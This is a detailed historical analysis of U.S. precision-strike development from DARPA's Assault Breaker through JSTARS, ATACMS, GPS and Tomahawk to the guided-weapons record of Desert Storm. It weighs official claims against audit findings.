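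The aircraft's own motion makes this harder. If it flies at 200 metres a second and points a beam one degree wide out to the side, the ground at the front edge of the beam approaches at about 1.7 metres a second and the ground at the rear edge recedes at the same speed. With simple filtering, a vehicle moving slower than that along the line of sight is lost among the ground echoes. The tank doing 36 kilometres an hour would disappear whenever it drove within about ten degrees of straight across the beam, and any tank that stopped would disappear too. The radar therefore needed a second mode, synthetic aperture, which combines echoes collected along a stretch of the flight path as if they came from one very long antenna. This produces a picture of the ground that includes parked vehicles.

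DARPA and the Air Force called this radar Pave Mover. They developed it from a synthetic-aperture radar that the Air Force was preparing for the TR-1 spy plane, and added the ability to detect movement. While demonstrating the AWACS aircraft in Europe, Air Force crews had also found that airborne radar could detect vehicles moving on the ground. The AWACS radar, which was meant for detecting low-flying planes, picked up traffic on German motorways.

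Pave Mover was to send its data to a ground station, where officers would compare it with other intelligence, choose a target and order a launch. Two related DARPA projects were supposed to help. BETA used computers to merge reports from many sensors, and CELT located enemy radio transmitters. Both worked in separate trials, but their schedules never matched Assault Breaker's, so DARPA did not test the three together.

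The missile would fly most of the way on inertial guidance, which calculates position from measured accelerations. That is enough to hit a fixed target, but a column moving at 30 kilometres an hour travels a kilometre and a half in three minutes. The radar therefore had to track both the column and the missile, and send the missile a correction before it released its load.

The load consisted of submunitions, small weapons that each had to find a tank without further help. DARPA tested two designs:

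- **The terminally guided submunition**, made by General Dynamics, fell to a few hundred metres and then glided level while its sensor swept a strip of ground 500 to 1,000 metres wide. When the sensor detected something that resembled a tank, the weapon steered into it and exploded on impact.
- **Skeet**, made by Avco, scanned the ground as it fell and fired a slug of metal at any tank it detected, from a distance of about 100 metres.

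Skeet-type and gliding weapons both attacked tanks from above, where the armour is thinnest. Skeet-type weapons cost a fifth to a tenth as much, but the gliding type could search about 50 times the area and pierce thicker armour. The gliding type therefore searched five to ten times as much ground per dollar. This advantage mattered a great deal if the missile arrived a little off target, and much less if it arrived directly over the column.

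Before the project's main trials, Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office (GAO) counted eleven steps between the radar's first survey of an area and a submunition's arrival at a tank, all of which had to work (*Decisions To Be Made In Charting Future Of DOD's Assault Breaker*, 1981). If each step independently had a 95 percent chance of success, the whole sequence would succeed 57 percent of the time. At 90 percent per step, it would succeed less than a third of the time, so Fossum's word "fragile" was fair.

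### The tests of 1979 to 1982

DARPA paid at least two firms to compete on each major component. Hughes and Norden built radars. Martin Marietta adapted the Patriot air-defence missile, and LTV adapted the Lance, an Army missile that normally carried a nuclear warhead. DARPA tested the parts separately before combining them. For example, engineers tried the submunitions' sensors from towers and aircraft in 1979, then dropped complete weapons in 1980.

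Some of the submunitions dropped in 1980 used millimetre-wave radar, which works through cloud and smoke much better than infrared does. They did not perform well enough, and DARPA ended work on them late that year. It continued with infrared, which can detect a tank's warm engine but works poorly in the same European weather that made the Air Force doubt laser guidance.

Pentagon officials told Congress in 1981 that they would fire six missiles of each type. The first two would carry dummy submunitions, the next two would attack stationary tanks, and the last two would test the whole system against moving tanks. The missiles proved accurate enough, but the trials did not get as far as planned. In the final series, at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico in late 1982, several tests failed and the Skeets hit nothing, but in the last test five of the General Dynamics submunitions each hit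 a different tank.

War on the Rocks dates this success to late 1981 and describes targets 90 miles away and missiles launched from both ground and air. Van Atta and colleagues date it to late 1982, which is more likely because officials had originally expected the ground-launched tests to finish in late 1981. Van Atta and colleagues are unclear about how the submunitions reached the tanks. Their history of the tests describes missiles carrying live submunitions, but a later passage says aircraft dropped them.

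On any of these accounts, the test left out most of what made the problem difficult. The tanks were parked, and a radar on the ground stood in for Pave Mover, so nobody tested whether an aircraft could track a missile and a moving column at the same time and guide one to the other. GAO had already reported that the trials would only simulate the data processing, command and communications. An Army study had called the planned conditions "benign", with none of the jamming, decoys and cluttered terrain of a real battlefield. The radar also could not distinguish tanks from trucks. Defence officials thought it might have to, because otherwise a commander could fire expensive missiles at supply vehicles.

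Five hits out of five is also a small sample. A submunition that hit only 55 percent of the time would get five out of five in about one test in twenty, and the failures earlier in the series suggest that this result was better than usual. The test did show that an infrared sensor small enough for a submunition could pick out a tank in the desert and guide the weapon into it.

In 1981 General Donald Keith, who ran Army research and procurement, told Congress that this was still far from a usable weapon. Engineers still had to shrink the sensor and warhead to fit a missile, and show that the submunition could leave the missile in flight and then search for a target. Congressional staff doubted that so much remained to be done. Keith replied that the technology existed but that turning it into a product was a substantial engineering task, as the next twenty years confirmed.

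GAO put spending on the demonstration at about $130 million through 1982. That was about 2.5 percent of the services' preliminary estimate of $5.3 billion for a minimum force, enough to cover the fronts of the two American corps in NATO. By February 1981, well before the final trials, the planned fielding date had slipped by five years, and officials blamed a shortage of money.

The demonstration may still have had an effect in Moscow, even though NATO could not yet use the weapon. According to War on the Rocks, Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, the Soviet chief of staff, responded to the American advances by recommending a "strategic pause" in buying weapons, because NATO seemed to be neutralising the Soviet advantage in numbers. Ogarkov was reacting to a wider modernisation of NATO's forces, so Assault Breaker was at most part of the reason.

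### The Army and the Air Force divide the system

Assault Breaker needed an Air Force radar, Pave Mover, to guide an Army missile, and neither service liked this arrangement. Army officers worried that the Air Force would be using the radar aircraft for something else when they needed it. They preferred the Army's own helicopter-borne radar, SOTAS. The Air Force wanted to use Pave Mover to direct its own aircraft to the tanks, and most of its weapons developers preferred cruise missiles, which fly like small aircraft, to ballistic missiles.

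General Donn Starry, who ran the Army's training and doctrine command and was shaping its plans for deep attack, and General William Creech, who ran the Air Force's Tactical Air Command, did agree that NATO needed this kind of radar. But they did not agree about the rest of the system. In 1978 a senior Army general told Moore that the Army disliked missiles and was eager to retire its Lance missile.

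According to War on the Rocks, Assault Breaker did not threaten either service's existing programmes. This was true of the demonstration, which cost little by the services' standards and used technology they were already developing, but less true of the finished system. A missile force that could destroy armour far behind the front would have raised the question of whether the Army needed so many new M1 tanks and the Air Force so many F-16s. Van Atta and colleagues think this was one of the main obstacles, and the services' later choices support that view.

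Congress and the Pentagon's civilian leaders tried to hold the project together because they were concerned that the two services were developing similar missiles. In 1982 James Wade, a senior research official, ordered the services to combine their work in a Joint Tactical Missile System. In 1983 the Pentagon grouped the missile, the radar and several related projects as joint programmes for attacking deep behind the front. It cancelled SOTAS and turned Pave Mover into the Joint Surveillance Target Attack Radar System, or JSTARS, under Air Force leadership.

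The joint missile program lasted about two years. While contractors were still studying the missile, the Army began specifying a weapon to fit its own rocket launcher, and the Air Force approached industry separately. An Army general told a House subcommittee that the joint plan was "overly restrictive" and would produce something that either did not work or cost more. In May 1984 the chiefs of the two services agreed that the Army would build a ground-launched ballistic missile and the Air Force would build an air-launched cruise missile. They also agreed to back a single radar aircraft, which the Air Force would fly and which would give ground commanders dedicated support. That September the Air Force withdrew its staff from the joint missile office.

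The agreement gave the Army a firmer promise of Air Force help than before, but it dropped the close connection between radar and missile on which the original idea depended. The Air Force began developing its cruise missile in 1986. By 1994 the estimated price had risen from $728,000 to more than $2 million per missile, and the Pentagon cancelled it.

NATO adopted the broader idea in November 1984 under the name Follow-on Forces Attack. General Bernard Rogers, the alliance's commander in Europe, had argued for it, encouraged by the results at White Sands. Some Europeans feared that it would take money and attention from the battle at the front, and that they would have to buy American equipment. When NATO accepted the mission, the weapons for it were still years away. The planning eventually included nearly 100 existing and planned systems, many of them ordinary aircraft and artillery.

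### JSTARS in development and in the Gulf

Until 1984, the services, the Pentagon and Congress debated which aircraft to use for JSTARS. Some members of Congress favoured a stealthy aircraft based on the experimental Tacit Blue. The services objected that it would be extremely expensive, and that stealth would be of little use to an aircraft that had to transmit powerful radar signals for hours. They chose the Boeing 707, an old airliner with plenty of room for computers and operators.

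Grumman won the development contract in September 1985, and the aircraft made its first full test flight with its radar in December 1988. In 1988 the Pentagon raised the planned fleet from 10 aircraft to 22 and decided to buy new airframes because refurbishing old ones was expensive. By late 1989 the price of new airframes had risen so much that the Pentagon went back to used ones. Initial operational capability was planned for 1997.

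The Air Force sent two aircraft that were still in development to the 1991 Gulf War. They were almost certainly E-8A test aircraft. Van Atta and colleagues call them E-8Cs, but that was the production model, which the Pentagon did not approve for production until 1993. Together the two aircraft flew 49 combat sorties and more than 500 hours. If they never flew at the same time, one of them was in the air for roughly half of the 43-day war.

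The episode closest to DARPA's original idea came during the battle for Khafji, a Saudi border town that Iraqi troops had entered. JSTARS detected a second force of 80 vehicles on its way there, and coalition aircraft stopped it before it could join the fight. When the Iraqis later withdrew from Kuwait City, the radar showed commanders the movement as it happened, and they sent aircraft against the columns. In both cases the radar worked as Strom had imagined, but the attacks came from crewed aircraft rather than missiles with homing submunitions.

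That substitution worked because by then coalition aircraft could fly over the Iraqi army at acceptable risk. NATO could not have counted on this over East Germany, and the missiles were meant to avoid sending crews through Soviet air defences. The Gulf War is therefore good evidence of the radar's value, but much weaker evidence about whether NATO could have stopped a Soviet second echelon.

JSTARS also helped search for Iraq's mobile Scud missiles. An Air Force white paper published by Air & Space Forces Magazine (1991) calls the F-15E strike aircraft "unusually effective" when JSTARS directed it to Scud locations. But the Air Force was judging its own performance soon after the war, and a launcher could move before the crew arrived.

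After the war Congress wanted to buy the aircraft sooner, but the Air Force resisted, arguing that the Gulf had also exposed faults that needed more work. Between December 1995 and March 1996, two aircraft flew 95 consecutive sorties over Bosnia and completed 98 percent of their missions, by the programme's own measure. But the Pentagon's operational testers found reason for caution. They reported that the engines were too weak to reach the required altitude, that equipment broke down too often, and that a heavily fuelled aircraft needed about 11,000 feet of runway when the NATO standard was 8,000. The Pentagon still approved full production in September 1996, with a planned fleet of 19. At that point the aircraft still could not send new target data to a missile in flight.

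### ATACMS and its first targets

The Army's missile program progressed faster, largely because the Army made the missile smaller. It designed the Army Tactical Missile System, or ATACMS, to fit the launcher of the Multiple Launch Rocket System, which had entered service in 1983, so artillery units could fire it without new launchers or a new kind of battalion. Van Atta and colleagues think this was probably critical to the Army's acceptance of the missile. But the smaller missile had less space for the submunitions, which were already proving hard to shrink.

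The Pentagon approved full-scale development in early 1986. LTV, one of the two firms whose missiles had flown in the Assault Breaker tests, won the contract. The first development flight took place in April 1988, and low-rate production began in January 1989 with an order for 66 missiles. The Army had intended to field the missiles first in Germany. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the Army sent the first unit to Saudi Arabia instead, and in September it completed an order for another 104 missiles.

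In August 1990, months before the war, a House Armed Services Committee report recommended cancelling both ATACMS and JSTARS, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Congress Bickered Over Weapons Now Proving Themselves in the Gulf*. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative research group, used the example to argue for more weapons spending. It also described ATACMS as an anti-armour missile, but the version used in the Gulf scattered small bomblets, as the non-nuclear Lance had done. These could wreck a radar, a truck or a missile launcher but were no use against a tank.

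According to DVIDS, the US military's media service, an artillery battalion fired the first ATACMS used in combat on 18 January 1991. It targeted an Iraqi SA-2 anti-aircraft missile site as part of the campaign to suppress Iraq's air defences. StrategyPage's *ATACMS Finally Gets Applause* (2025) gives the missile's range as about 165 kilometres. The Army fired 32 during the war, about half of the first year's order. Other targets included supply sites, artillery and rocket positions, and bridges.

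These shots were useful and spared aircrews some dangerous flights. But 32 missiles were too few to affect the campaign much, and DVIDS says that artillery raids in general gave only marginal support to attacks behind the front. War on the Rocks writes that the Army used the missiles "in conjunction with JSTARS". JSTARS could not guide a missile in flight, so at most the radar helped commanders choose targets.

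### The submunition that was not ready

The submunitions that had scored Assault Breaker's five hits took longest to become a weapon. The Army postponed an anti-tank warhead to a later version of ATACMS, Block II. In 1988, six years after the White Sands trial, it ordered more work on an infrared submunition to prove the principle, and in August 1989 it gave contracts to General Dynamics and Raytheon. Britain, France and West Germany, which were partners in the rocket launcher, complicated matters by preferring millimetre-wave sensors, the kind that had failed in 1980.

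Skeet, which had hit nothing in the final trials, eventually had more success in an Air Force bomb called the Sensor-Fuzed Weapon. An aircraft has more room than a missile, so engineers had less need to miniaturise, and the submunition did not have to survive a missile flight. The Air Force still took nearly fifteen years to field the bomb, and by then the Warsaw Pact no longer existed. Aircrews also remained in danger, because they had to release the first version fairly close to the target.

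The Army eventually chose a different weapon for Block II, the Brilliant Anti-Armor submunition, or BAT, which the Pentagon had started as a secret project in 1984. It was about 36 inches long and weighed 44 pounds. It detected vehicles by sound, then used an infrared sensor to home in on one. Because it could search a large area, it could make up for errors in the target's reported position. DARPA had tried to solve the same problem by having a radar correct the missile in flight.

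BAT entered full development in May 1991, three months after the war ended. The Army had planned to deliver it with the Air Force's troubled cruise missile, but had to switch to ATACMS. The switch and technical faults delayed BAT by at least three years. The Army received a limited number from 2002, thirteen to a missile, and in 2003 cancelled Block II, the ATACMS version that carried them. DARPA's short history, *Assault Breaker*, nevertheless lists BAT among the systems "ultimately fielded with high success", a description that reasonably fits JSTARS and ATACMS but not BAT.

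The cancellation came twenty-one years after the five hits at White Sands. By then the Army and the Air Force had a radar that could follow columns of vehicles and a missile that could reach them, but they never fielded the complete system, in which the radar would guide the missile and the missile's submunitions would destroy the tanks.

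## Why were GPS and cruise missiles only partly ready by 1991?

Satellite navigation helped American troops cross the Iraqi desert in 1991, and American ships fired nearly 300 cruise missiles, but neither system was complete. The Global Positioning System (GPS) had 16 working satellites instead of the planned 24, and the armed forces had few military receivers. The Navy's Tomahawk cruise missile had been in service since 1984, but it navigated by comparing the ground below with stored maps, a method that worked poorly over flat desert.

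### Position from four clocks

A GPS satellite carries a very accurate clock and a radio that broadcasts the time and the satellite's position. A receiver works out how long the signal took to arrive. Radio waves travel about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond (a billionth of a second), so the receiver can calculate the distance from the delay. The satellites orbit about 20,200 kilometres up, so a signal from directly overhead takes about 67 thousandths of a second to arrive.

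If the receiver's clock were perfect, three distances would be enough to fix its position. But a portable receiver has a cheap clock, and an error of one millionth of a second makes every distance wrong by 300 metres. Because the error is the same for all the satellites, a fourth signal makes it possible to calculate and remove it. If the receiver's clock is fast by *b*, the measured distance to satellite *i* is

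*p*ᵢ = √[(*x* − *x*ᵢ)² + (*y* − *y*ᵢ)² + (*z* − *z*ᵢ)²] + *cb*

where (*x*, *y*, *z*) is the receiver's position, (*x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ, *z*ᵢ) is the satellite's and *c* is the speed of light. There are four unknowns, *x*, *y*, *z* and *b*, so the receiver needs four such equations. As Weeden (2025) points out, the calculation also sets the receiver's clock, and many civilian users now value GPS mainly for the time.

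This method cannot correct an error in one satellite's clock, and an error of 30 nanoseconds makes the distance wrong by nine metres. The satellites therefore carry atomic clocks, and ground controllers had to send the early satellites new data every three or four days.

The need for four signals also means that a partial constellation works only part of the time. The satellites circle the Earth every twelve hours, and each is above the horizon for about 38 percent of the Earth's surface at any moment. With 24 satellites, an average place has about nine above its horizon, and with 16 it has about six. Hills may block satellites low in the sky, and satellites bunched together give a poor position, so an average of six leaves periods with fewer than four usable signals. Unlike the F-117, which could bomb targets even in small numbers, GPS with only a dozen satellites left users without a position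 for much of the day.

### From approval to sixteen satellites

GPS began as a merger of rival Navy and Air Force projects. The Navy had used satellites to help submarines navigate since the early 1960s, while the Air Force had designed a better signal. Both services had proposed putting atomic clocks in the satellites, but only the Navy was testing precise clocks in orbit. In April 1973 the Deputy Secretary of Defense ordered the services to develop one system together. According to the RAND study *The Global Positioning System* (Pace and colleagues, 1995), the Pentagon's review council rejected the first proposal that August because it was the Air Force's design under a new name. Colonel Brad Parkinson, the programme director, then negotiated a compromise that kept the Air Force signal but used orbits based on the Navy's. The council approved it on 17 December 1973.

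Testing went fairly quickly. In 1977 engineers tested receivers in the Arizona desert, using transmitters on the ground in place of satellites. The first developmental GPS satellite reached orbit in February 1978. By the end of that year four were in orbit, and the programme office was testing receivers on aircraft, ships and jeeps, and in 25-pound backpacks. The Pentagon approved full-scale development in August 1979.

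In 1979 the Office of the Secretary of Defense cut about $500 million, or 30 percent, from the GPS budget for 1981 to 1986. The programme reduced the planned constellation from 24 satellites to 18 plus three spares, and dropped plans for a limited early service in 1981. GPS also lost all its funding in the budgets for 1980 to 1982 before the Secretary's office restored it. Pace and colleagues explain that every service would use GPS but none was eager to pay for it, and that its value was less obvious than a tank's or an aircraft's. The programme office tried to win support by promising more accurate bombing, although GPS did very little to guide bombs in 1991.

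The explosion of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 caused the next delay. The Pentagon had made the shuttle its main launcher, and no other rocket was ready to carry the next series of GPS satellites. The programme switched to the Delta II rocket, but the first launch of the new series came two years late, in February 1989. Eleven developmental satellites had been launched by 1985, and all but one survived launch. Several lasted far beyond their three-year design life, which helped keep a partial service going.

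In 1983 the White House expected GPS to be operational in 1988. The Pentagon declared initial operational capability in December 1993, five years late, and full capability in 1995, nearly 22 years after the program was approved. The *Challenger* accident explains about two of the five years. The budget cut alone cannot explain the rest, because the 1983 forecast came after it. In 1988 the Air Force restored the larger constellation, after finding that 18 satellites performed inadequately. Having more satellites to launch may explain part of the remaining delay.

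### Commercial receivers

The armed forces also needed receivers, and the programme office did not award its first major contract for them until April 1985. When Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the military had only a small stock. The Pentagon bought about 10,000 from Trimble Navigation and 3,000 from Magellan Systems, both American companies that sold to civilians. Pace and colleagues report that close to 90 percent of the receivers used in the war were commercial models. When the ground attack began, soldiers may have had far fewer receivers than the Pentagon had bought. On average, each Army tank or mechanised infantry company had at least one. Some crews taped them to vehicles or helicopter instrument panels.

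The companies could supply them because surveyors had been buying GPS equipment since the mid-1980s. A surveyor could wait for four satellites to appear and process the measurements later, so an incomplete constellation was still useful. GPS surveys cost a tenth to a fifth as much as conventional ones. Sales to surveyors kept the industry going during the gap in launches after *Challenger* and paid for research into better receivers. This market was partly the result of a 1973 Pentagon memo that, according to Weeden, told the designers from the start to consider civilian needs. Weeden finds that President Reagan's 1983 announcement, which many histories credit with opening GPS to civilians, publicised the existing plan without changing it. Reagan made the announcement after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed off course.

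In March 1990 the Pentagon began adding a random error to the civilian GPS signal so that enemies could not use its full accuracy. Under this practice, called selective availability, civilian users could count on an accuracy of only about 100 metres. The error also affected American soldiers who used commercial receivers, so the government switched it off from August 1990 to July 1991. Anyone on the Iraqi side with a commercial receiver would have had the same improvement.

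GPS helped units keep their direction across a desert with few roads or landmarks, even in sandstorms, and let artillery crews establish their own position before firing. Some F-16s, B-52s and tanker aircraft carried receivers, and rescue teams used them to reach downed aircrew. Ground controllers positioned newly launched satellites to best cover the Gulf, and coalition forces could get a position almost all day. One allied commander called GPS and night-vision equipment the two potential war winners. That opinion is hard to test, but accurate navigation clearly mattered to an army crossing open desert.

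### GPS-guided bombs came later

Coalition forces used more than 17,000 guided weapons in the war, but according to Watts only 35 of them, all cruise missiles, used GPS. An aircraft with a GPS receiver could determine its own position more accurately before dropping a bomb, but GPS did not guide the bomb as it fell.

Engineers had been working on something close to a GPS-guided bomb for a decade. Around 1981 Northrop began developing a tail kit that would use inertial guidance to steer a bomb to a set of coordinates. Louis Cerrato, an official at Eglin Air Force Base, took up the idea in 1985 because such a bomb would work through cloud. In early 1989 the Air Force dropped a test bomb from 20,000 feet, about five miles from its target. The test succeeded, but neither the Air Force nor the Navy was interested enough to turn the kit into a weapon.

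The war changed this by showing how useful guided bombs were and how often cloud and smoke stopped crews from aiming a laser. In 1991 the services merged their separate efforts into what became the Joint Direct Attack Munition, or JDAM. Developers expected half the bombs to land within 30 metres of the target with inertial guidance alone. They expected GPS to reduce that distance to about 13 metres, and tests in 1996 achieved about 10. JDAM entered service in December 1998, and B-2 bombers first used it in combat over Serbia in 1999. By the Air Force's own assessment, more than 80 percent of the roughly 650 bombs they dropped hit their targets.

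The kits bought through 2005 averaged about $21,000 each, but only because the government had already paid for the satellites. Pace and colleagues put spending on GPS, including launches, at more than $8 billion by 1995. Upkeep was also a barrier for rivals. Watts notes that Russia had a complete constellation of its own navigation satellites only in 1995 and then could not afford to replace them as they failed.

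### Tomahawk and its maps

Cruise missiles had existed since the 1940s, but the American models of the 1950s were large, unreliable and inaccurate. The Snark, for example, weighed 49,000 pounds at launch. In 1967 the Williams Research Company demonstrated a jet engine that was only 12 inches across, weighed 68 pounds and produced 430 pounds of thrust. Engines of this family made Tomahawk possible, which weighs about 2,900 pounds without its booster and fits in a submarine's torpedo tube.

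Long flights made guidance difficult. By 1970 a good inertial system drifted by about a third of a nautical mile per hour. At 350 knots, a flight of 1,000 nautical miles takes nearly three hours, enough to put the missile well over a kilometre off course. Engineers corrected this drift with terrain contour matching. A radar altimeter measures the rise and fall of the ground along part of the route, and the missile's computer matches that pattern to a stored map to find its position and correct its course. Near the target, a conventional Tomahawk makes a finer correction by comparing a camera's view of the ground with stored black-and-white images.

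In 1973 the Pentagon told the Navy and the Air Force to share the main components of their cruise missile programmes. The Air Force fielded its air-launched missile in 1982 and the Navy fielded Tomahawk in 1984. The missiles were intended in large part for nuclear war. The air-launched missile carried a nuclear warhead, and it became more important to the Air Force after President Carter cancelled the B-1 bomber in 1977, because the old B-52s then needed a weapon they could fire from a distance.

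Terrain matching required analysts to prepare grids of ground heights for every checkpoint, using data from reconnaissance satellites where the target was inside the Soviet Union. Planning a new route typically took days. Planners could do much of this work in advance for known Soviet targets, but a commander in a fast-moving war could not wait that long for each new target.

Iraq's flat desert was a further difficulty because it has few distinctive rises and dips. The Defense Mapping Agency struggled to produce usable routes, so missiles repeatedly followed the same few paths and alerted the defenders. On 1 February 1991 the Navy fired six missiles in a stream at Rasheed airfield, near Baghdad. They arrived in the area at about 11 in the morning, Iraqi gunners fired at them, and only two reached the target.

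### The secret GPS missile

The Air Force already had a cruise missile that did not need terrain maps. After the American air raid on Libya in April 1986, it asked Boeing to convert some of its nuclear cruise missiles into conventional ones. Boeing replaced the nuclear warhead with conventional explosives, and terrain matching with a GPS receiver. According to *CALCM*, an article in an engineering magazine by a former Boeing employee, the company developed, tested and fielded the Conventional Air Launched Cruise Missile in a year, from mid-1986 to mid-1987. Boeing could work that fast because the airframe, the engine and most of the guidance already existed. At most ten GPS satellites can have been working at the time, so planners would probably have had to time an attack for when enough were overhead.

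The missile then went through four years of operational testing before its first use in combat. Seven B-52s left Louisiana to open the air campaign in January 1991. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Secret Squirrels* describes a flight of more than 35 hours and 14,000 miles, at the time the longest combat mission ever flown. The aircraft carried 39 missiles, and the crews launched all but four, which had developed faults. The government kept the weapon secret until 1992.

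GPS should have made the missions much easier to plan, and Watts writes that it did, but GAO's *Cruise Missiles* (1995) puts the average planning time for a new target at about the same as Tomahawk's. Crews could, however, receive a new target while flying to the launch point. The missile was also only about half as accurate as Tomahawk, and its warhead penetrated poorly, so it was unsuitable for small or hardened targets.

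### How many cruise missiles hit

GAO counted 297 attempts by the Navy to launch Tomahawks. Nine missiles did not leave their launchers and six more failed soon after launch, so 282 flew on towards Iraq. Watts says 298 were fired, which probably counts attempts. Nearly three-quarters of the missiles later analysed were launched in the first three days. Most arrived in daylight, to keep up pressure on Baghdad when the F-117s were not flying.

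Estimates of the cruise missiles' accuracy fell sharply after the war. In April 1991 the Joint Chiefs of Staff estimated that 85 percent had hit their targets. The Center for Naval Analyses and the Defense Intelligence Agency later examined photographs of the damage and could assess 230 of the missiles. According to a 1997 GAO review, they found that about as many had never arrived as had hit. Others arrived but landed too far away to do damage, so probably slightly less than half hit. Even slight damage from a missile that landed in the dirt nearby could count as a hit.

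The government removed the exact rate from the published review, but sources with access to the classified data told the Los Angeles Times in 1992 that slightly more than half of the missiles had hit their targets. In March 1996 Navy Secretary John Dalton told the Senate that the success rate was "approaching 60 percent", according to Inside Defense. The two figures may not be comparable, because the Navy had argued in 1992 that a missile could succeed without striking its target.

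Iraqi gunfire does not explain most of the missing missiles. The naval analyst Norman Friedman, quoted by PBS, thought gunners shot down between two and six, but the study implies that about a hundred never arrived. Navigation errors and mechanical faults are more likely causes, though the published findings do not distinguish between the two.

Even a Tomahawk that hit its target could do little damage to a strong building. Two struck Baghdad's air defence centre and left only small craters in its 11-foot-thick reinforced concrete roof. The missiles were more useful against exposed equipment. On the first day of the war, planners sent 18 carrying rolls of carbon fibre to short-circuit Iraq's electricity network without destroying the generators.

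The Navy launched no Tomahawks after 1 February, although the war lasted another four weeks. An Air Force-sponsored survey gave two possible reasons why General Norman Schwarzkopf, who commanded the campaign, approved no more. Television pictures of daytime strikes on Baghdad had caused concern in Washington, and the missiles seemed too expensive for their small warheads. GAO later put the price of a Tomahawk at about $1.1 million, compared with about $60,000 for a large laser-guided bomb.

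The same model's success rates were 20 to 35 percent higher in two raids on Baghdad in 1993 than in the war. In April that year the Navy began receiving a new version with GPS, which no longer depended on distinctive terrain for its route. Together with better planning computers, the new version cut mission preparation time by about 90 percent.

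## What did the precision-strike force do in Desert Storm?

The coalition bombed Iraq and its army for 38 days before starting a ground war that lasted about 100 hours. Aircraft used guided weapons against many of the most important targets, although these weapons made up only about 8 percent of the tonnage. Auditors who later reviewed the records found that the new weapons had performed well, but less well than the Pentagon and the manufacturers had claimed.

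### The campaign and its losses

Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990. The United States and its partners spent nearly six months moving forces to the region, and Iraq did not try to stop them. The bombing began on 17 January 1991. Aircraft flew about 40,000 ground-attack sorties and 50,000 support sorties, according to GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1997), an evaluation of the air campaign written for Congress. American aircraft dropped bombs at 85 percent of the average daily tonnage of the American bombing of Germany and Japan in the Second World War.

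Iraq launched only one ground offensive, at Khafji in late January. Coalition ground forces attacked on 24 February. Armoured units drove through the desert west of the main Iraqi defences to reach the Republican Guard, the best-equipped part of Iraq's army. They covered more than 250 miles in 100 hours, according to *Conduct of the Persian Gulf War* (1992), the Department of Defense's final report to Congress. By the time a ceasefire took effect on 28 February, many of the Guard's tanks had escaped across the Euphrates.

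The coalition lost 38 fixed-wing aircraft, and another 48 came back damaged. That is roughly one loss for every thousand ground-attack sorties, compared with about one in twenty for the Israelis over the Golan Heights on 7 October 1973. American commanders estimated soon after the war that Iraq had lost roughly 3,800 tanks, while the United States lost 15.

About 150 Americans died in combat. Nobody knows how many Iraqi soldiers were killed. In 1991 the Defense Intelligence Agency estimated about 100,000, but warned that this could be wrong by half or more. Some later estimates are below 10,000. The number is uncertain partly because so many soldiers deserted before and during the bombing that analysts could not tell how many remained in their positions.

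### How much of the force was new

Ordinary unguided bombs made up about 92 percent of the tonnage. They cost $649 each on average, while a laser-guided bomb cost more than $30,000. The guided 8 percent therefore accounted for about 84 percent of munitions spending. Guided weapons' share of the tonnage hardly changed from week to week, so commanders were not shifting to them as the war went on.

GAO found several reasons for this. Cloud and smoke often ruled out guided bombs, and commanders frequently told pilots to save them because stocks were small. Some crews could use them only on tanks, armoured carriers and artillery. Many targets, such as supply depots and troop positions, were also so large that an exact hit mattered less.

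Old aircraft did most of the bombing. The B-52, a bomber designed around 1950, dropped at least 25,000 tons of unguided bombs, and the F-16 dropped at least 21,000. There is no comparable total for the A-10, a cheap attack aircraft that flew more than 8,000 sorties, because its records were too confused to use. Iraqi prisoners said they had feared the B-52 and the A-10 most.

The United States sent about 1,000 combat aircraft, not counting tankers and other support aircraft. On the first day, 229 of them could mark a target with a laser and drop a guided bomb on it. Half of the 229 were Navy A-6Es, which dropped only about 7 percent of the laser-guided bombs used in the war. About a tenth of the combat aircraft, 42 F-117s and 64 F-111Fs, did most of the guided bombing of strategic targets, which planners had chosen for their importance to Iraq's leadership, economy and armed forces. These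 aircraft dropped at least 3,650 tons of guided bombs on those targets.

### Suppressing the air defences

Iraq's air defence network was weaker than it looked. Its designers had prepared for limited raids by Iran from the east and Israel from the west, but the coalition attacked mainly from the south with far more aircraft. The network also depended on a few control centres, which were good targets for F-117s on the first night.

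Lockheed later wrote that its F-117s had hit 37 important targets that night and "collapsed Saddam Hussein's air defense system", but the F-117 unit's records show recorded hits on only 21 of the 37. Planners assigned 60 bombs to these targets. Pilots did not drop 13, 16 missed, and 31 were recorded as hits. Fifteen of the 37 targets belonged to the air defence network, and the F-117s hit nine of those. Intelligence analysts assessed the damage at eleven of the fifteen and found that eight needed further attack, two did not, and one was unclear.

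At least 167 other aircraft attacked air defence targets, so the stealth aircraft cannot have disabled the network alone. The network also did not collapse in a single night. Air Force intelligence described it as "crippled but information is still being passed" on the third day and "down but not out" on the fifth.

The combined effort nevertheless worked. Iraqi crews fired about 151 radar-guided missiles in the last eight days of the air war, mostly without using their radars, and only two hit anything. The crews probably left their radars off because switching one on invited an attack by an anti-radar missile.

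Anti-aircraft guns and small heat-seeking missiles were harder to suppress because Iraq had a great many of them and they had no large radars that could be located. They shot down or damaged four times as many aircraft as radar-guided missiles did. To avoid them, commanders forbade most low-level attacks early in the war, and most aircraft then released their bombs from above 12,000 to 15,000 feet. The number of aircraft lost or damaged fell from 6.2 a day in the first five days to about 1.5 a day afterwards. But pilots had trained mainly for low-level attacks, and from the new height targets were harder to identify and unguided bombs were much less accurate.

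### The F-117's record

Supporters of stealth often say that F-117s flew 2 percent of the combat sorties but attacked more than 40 percent of the strategic targets. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GAO Launches a Dud* repeats this comparison. GAO's data support the second figure, implying that F-117s attacked about 380 of the 862 strategic targets with usable records, or 44 percent. But the Air Force's annual report for 1995 changed "attacked" to "destroyed", which nobody could have established. Other aircraft also bombed more than half of the F-117's targets.

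The 2 percent figure is less informative, because it compares the F-117 with aircraft that had other jobs, including fighters that could not bomb. On the first day, the F-117 made up 16 percent of American aircraft able to guide their own laser bombs, and 32 percent of those able to deliver the type that penetrates hardened buildings. Its share of the targets was still well above 16 percent, but the gap is much smaller than in the popular comparison.

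The most disputed number is the F-117's hit rate. The Pentagon told Congress that F-117s had dropped 2,040 bombs and hit the target with 1,634, or 80 percent. When GAO checked the unit's database, it found 1,677 recorded hits, of which 535 lacked supporting video or conflicted with other information. For some, the video had failed, and for others, a note beside the "hit" recorded a dud or a strike on the wrong bunker. Excluding all 535 lowers the hit rate to about 55 percent.

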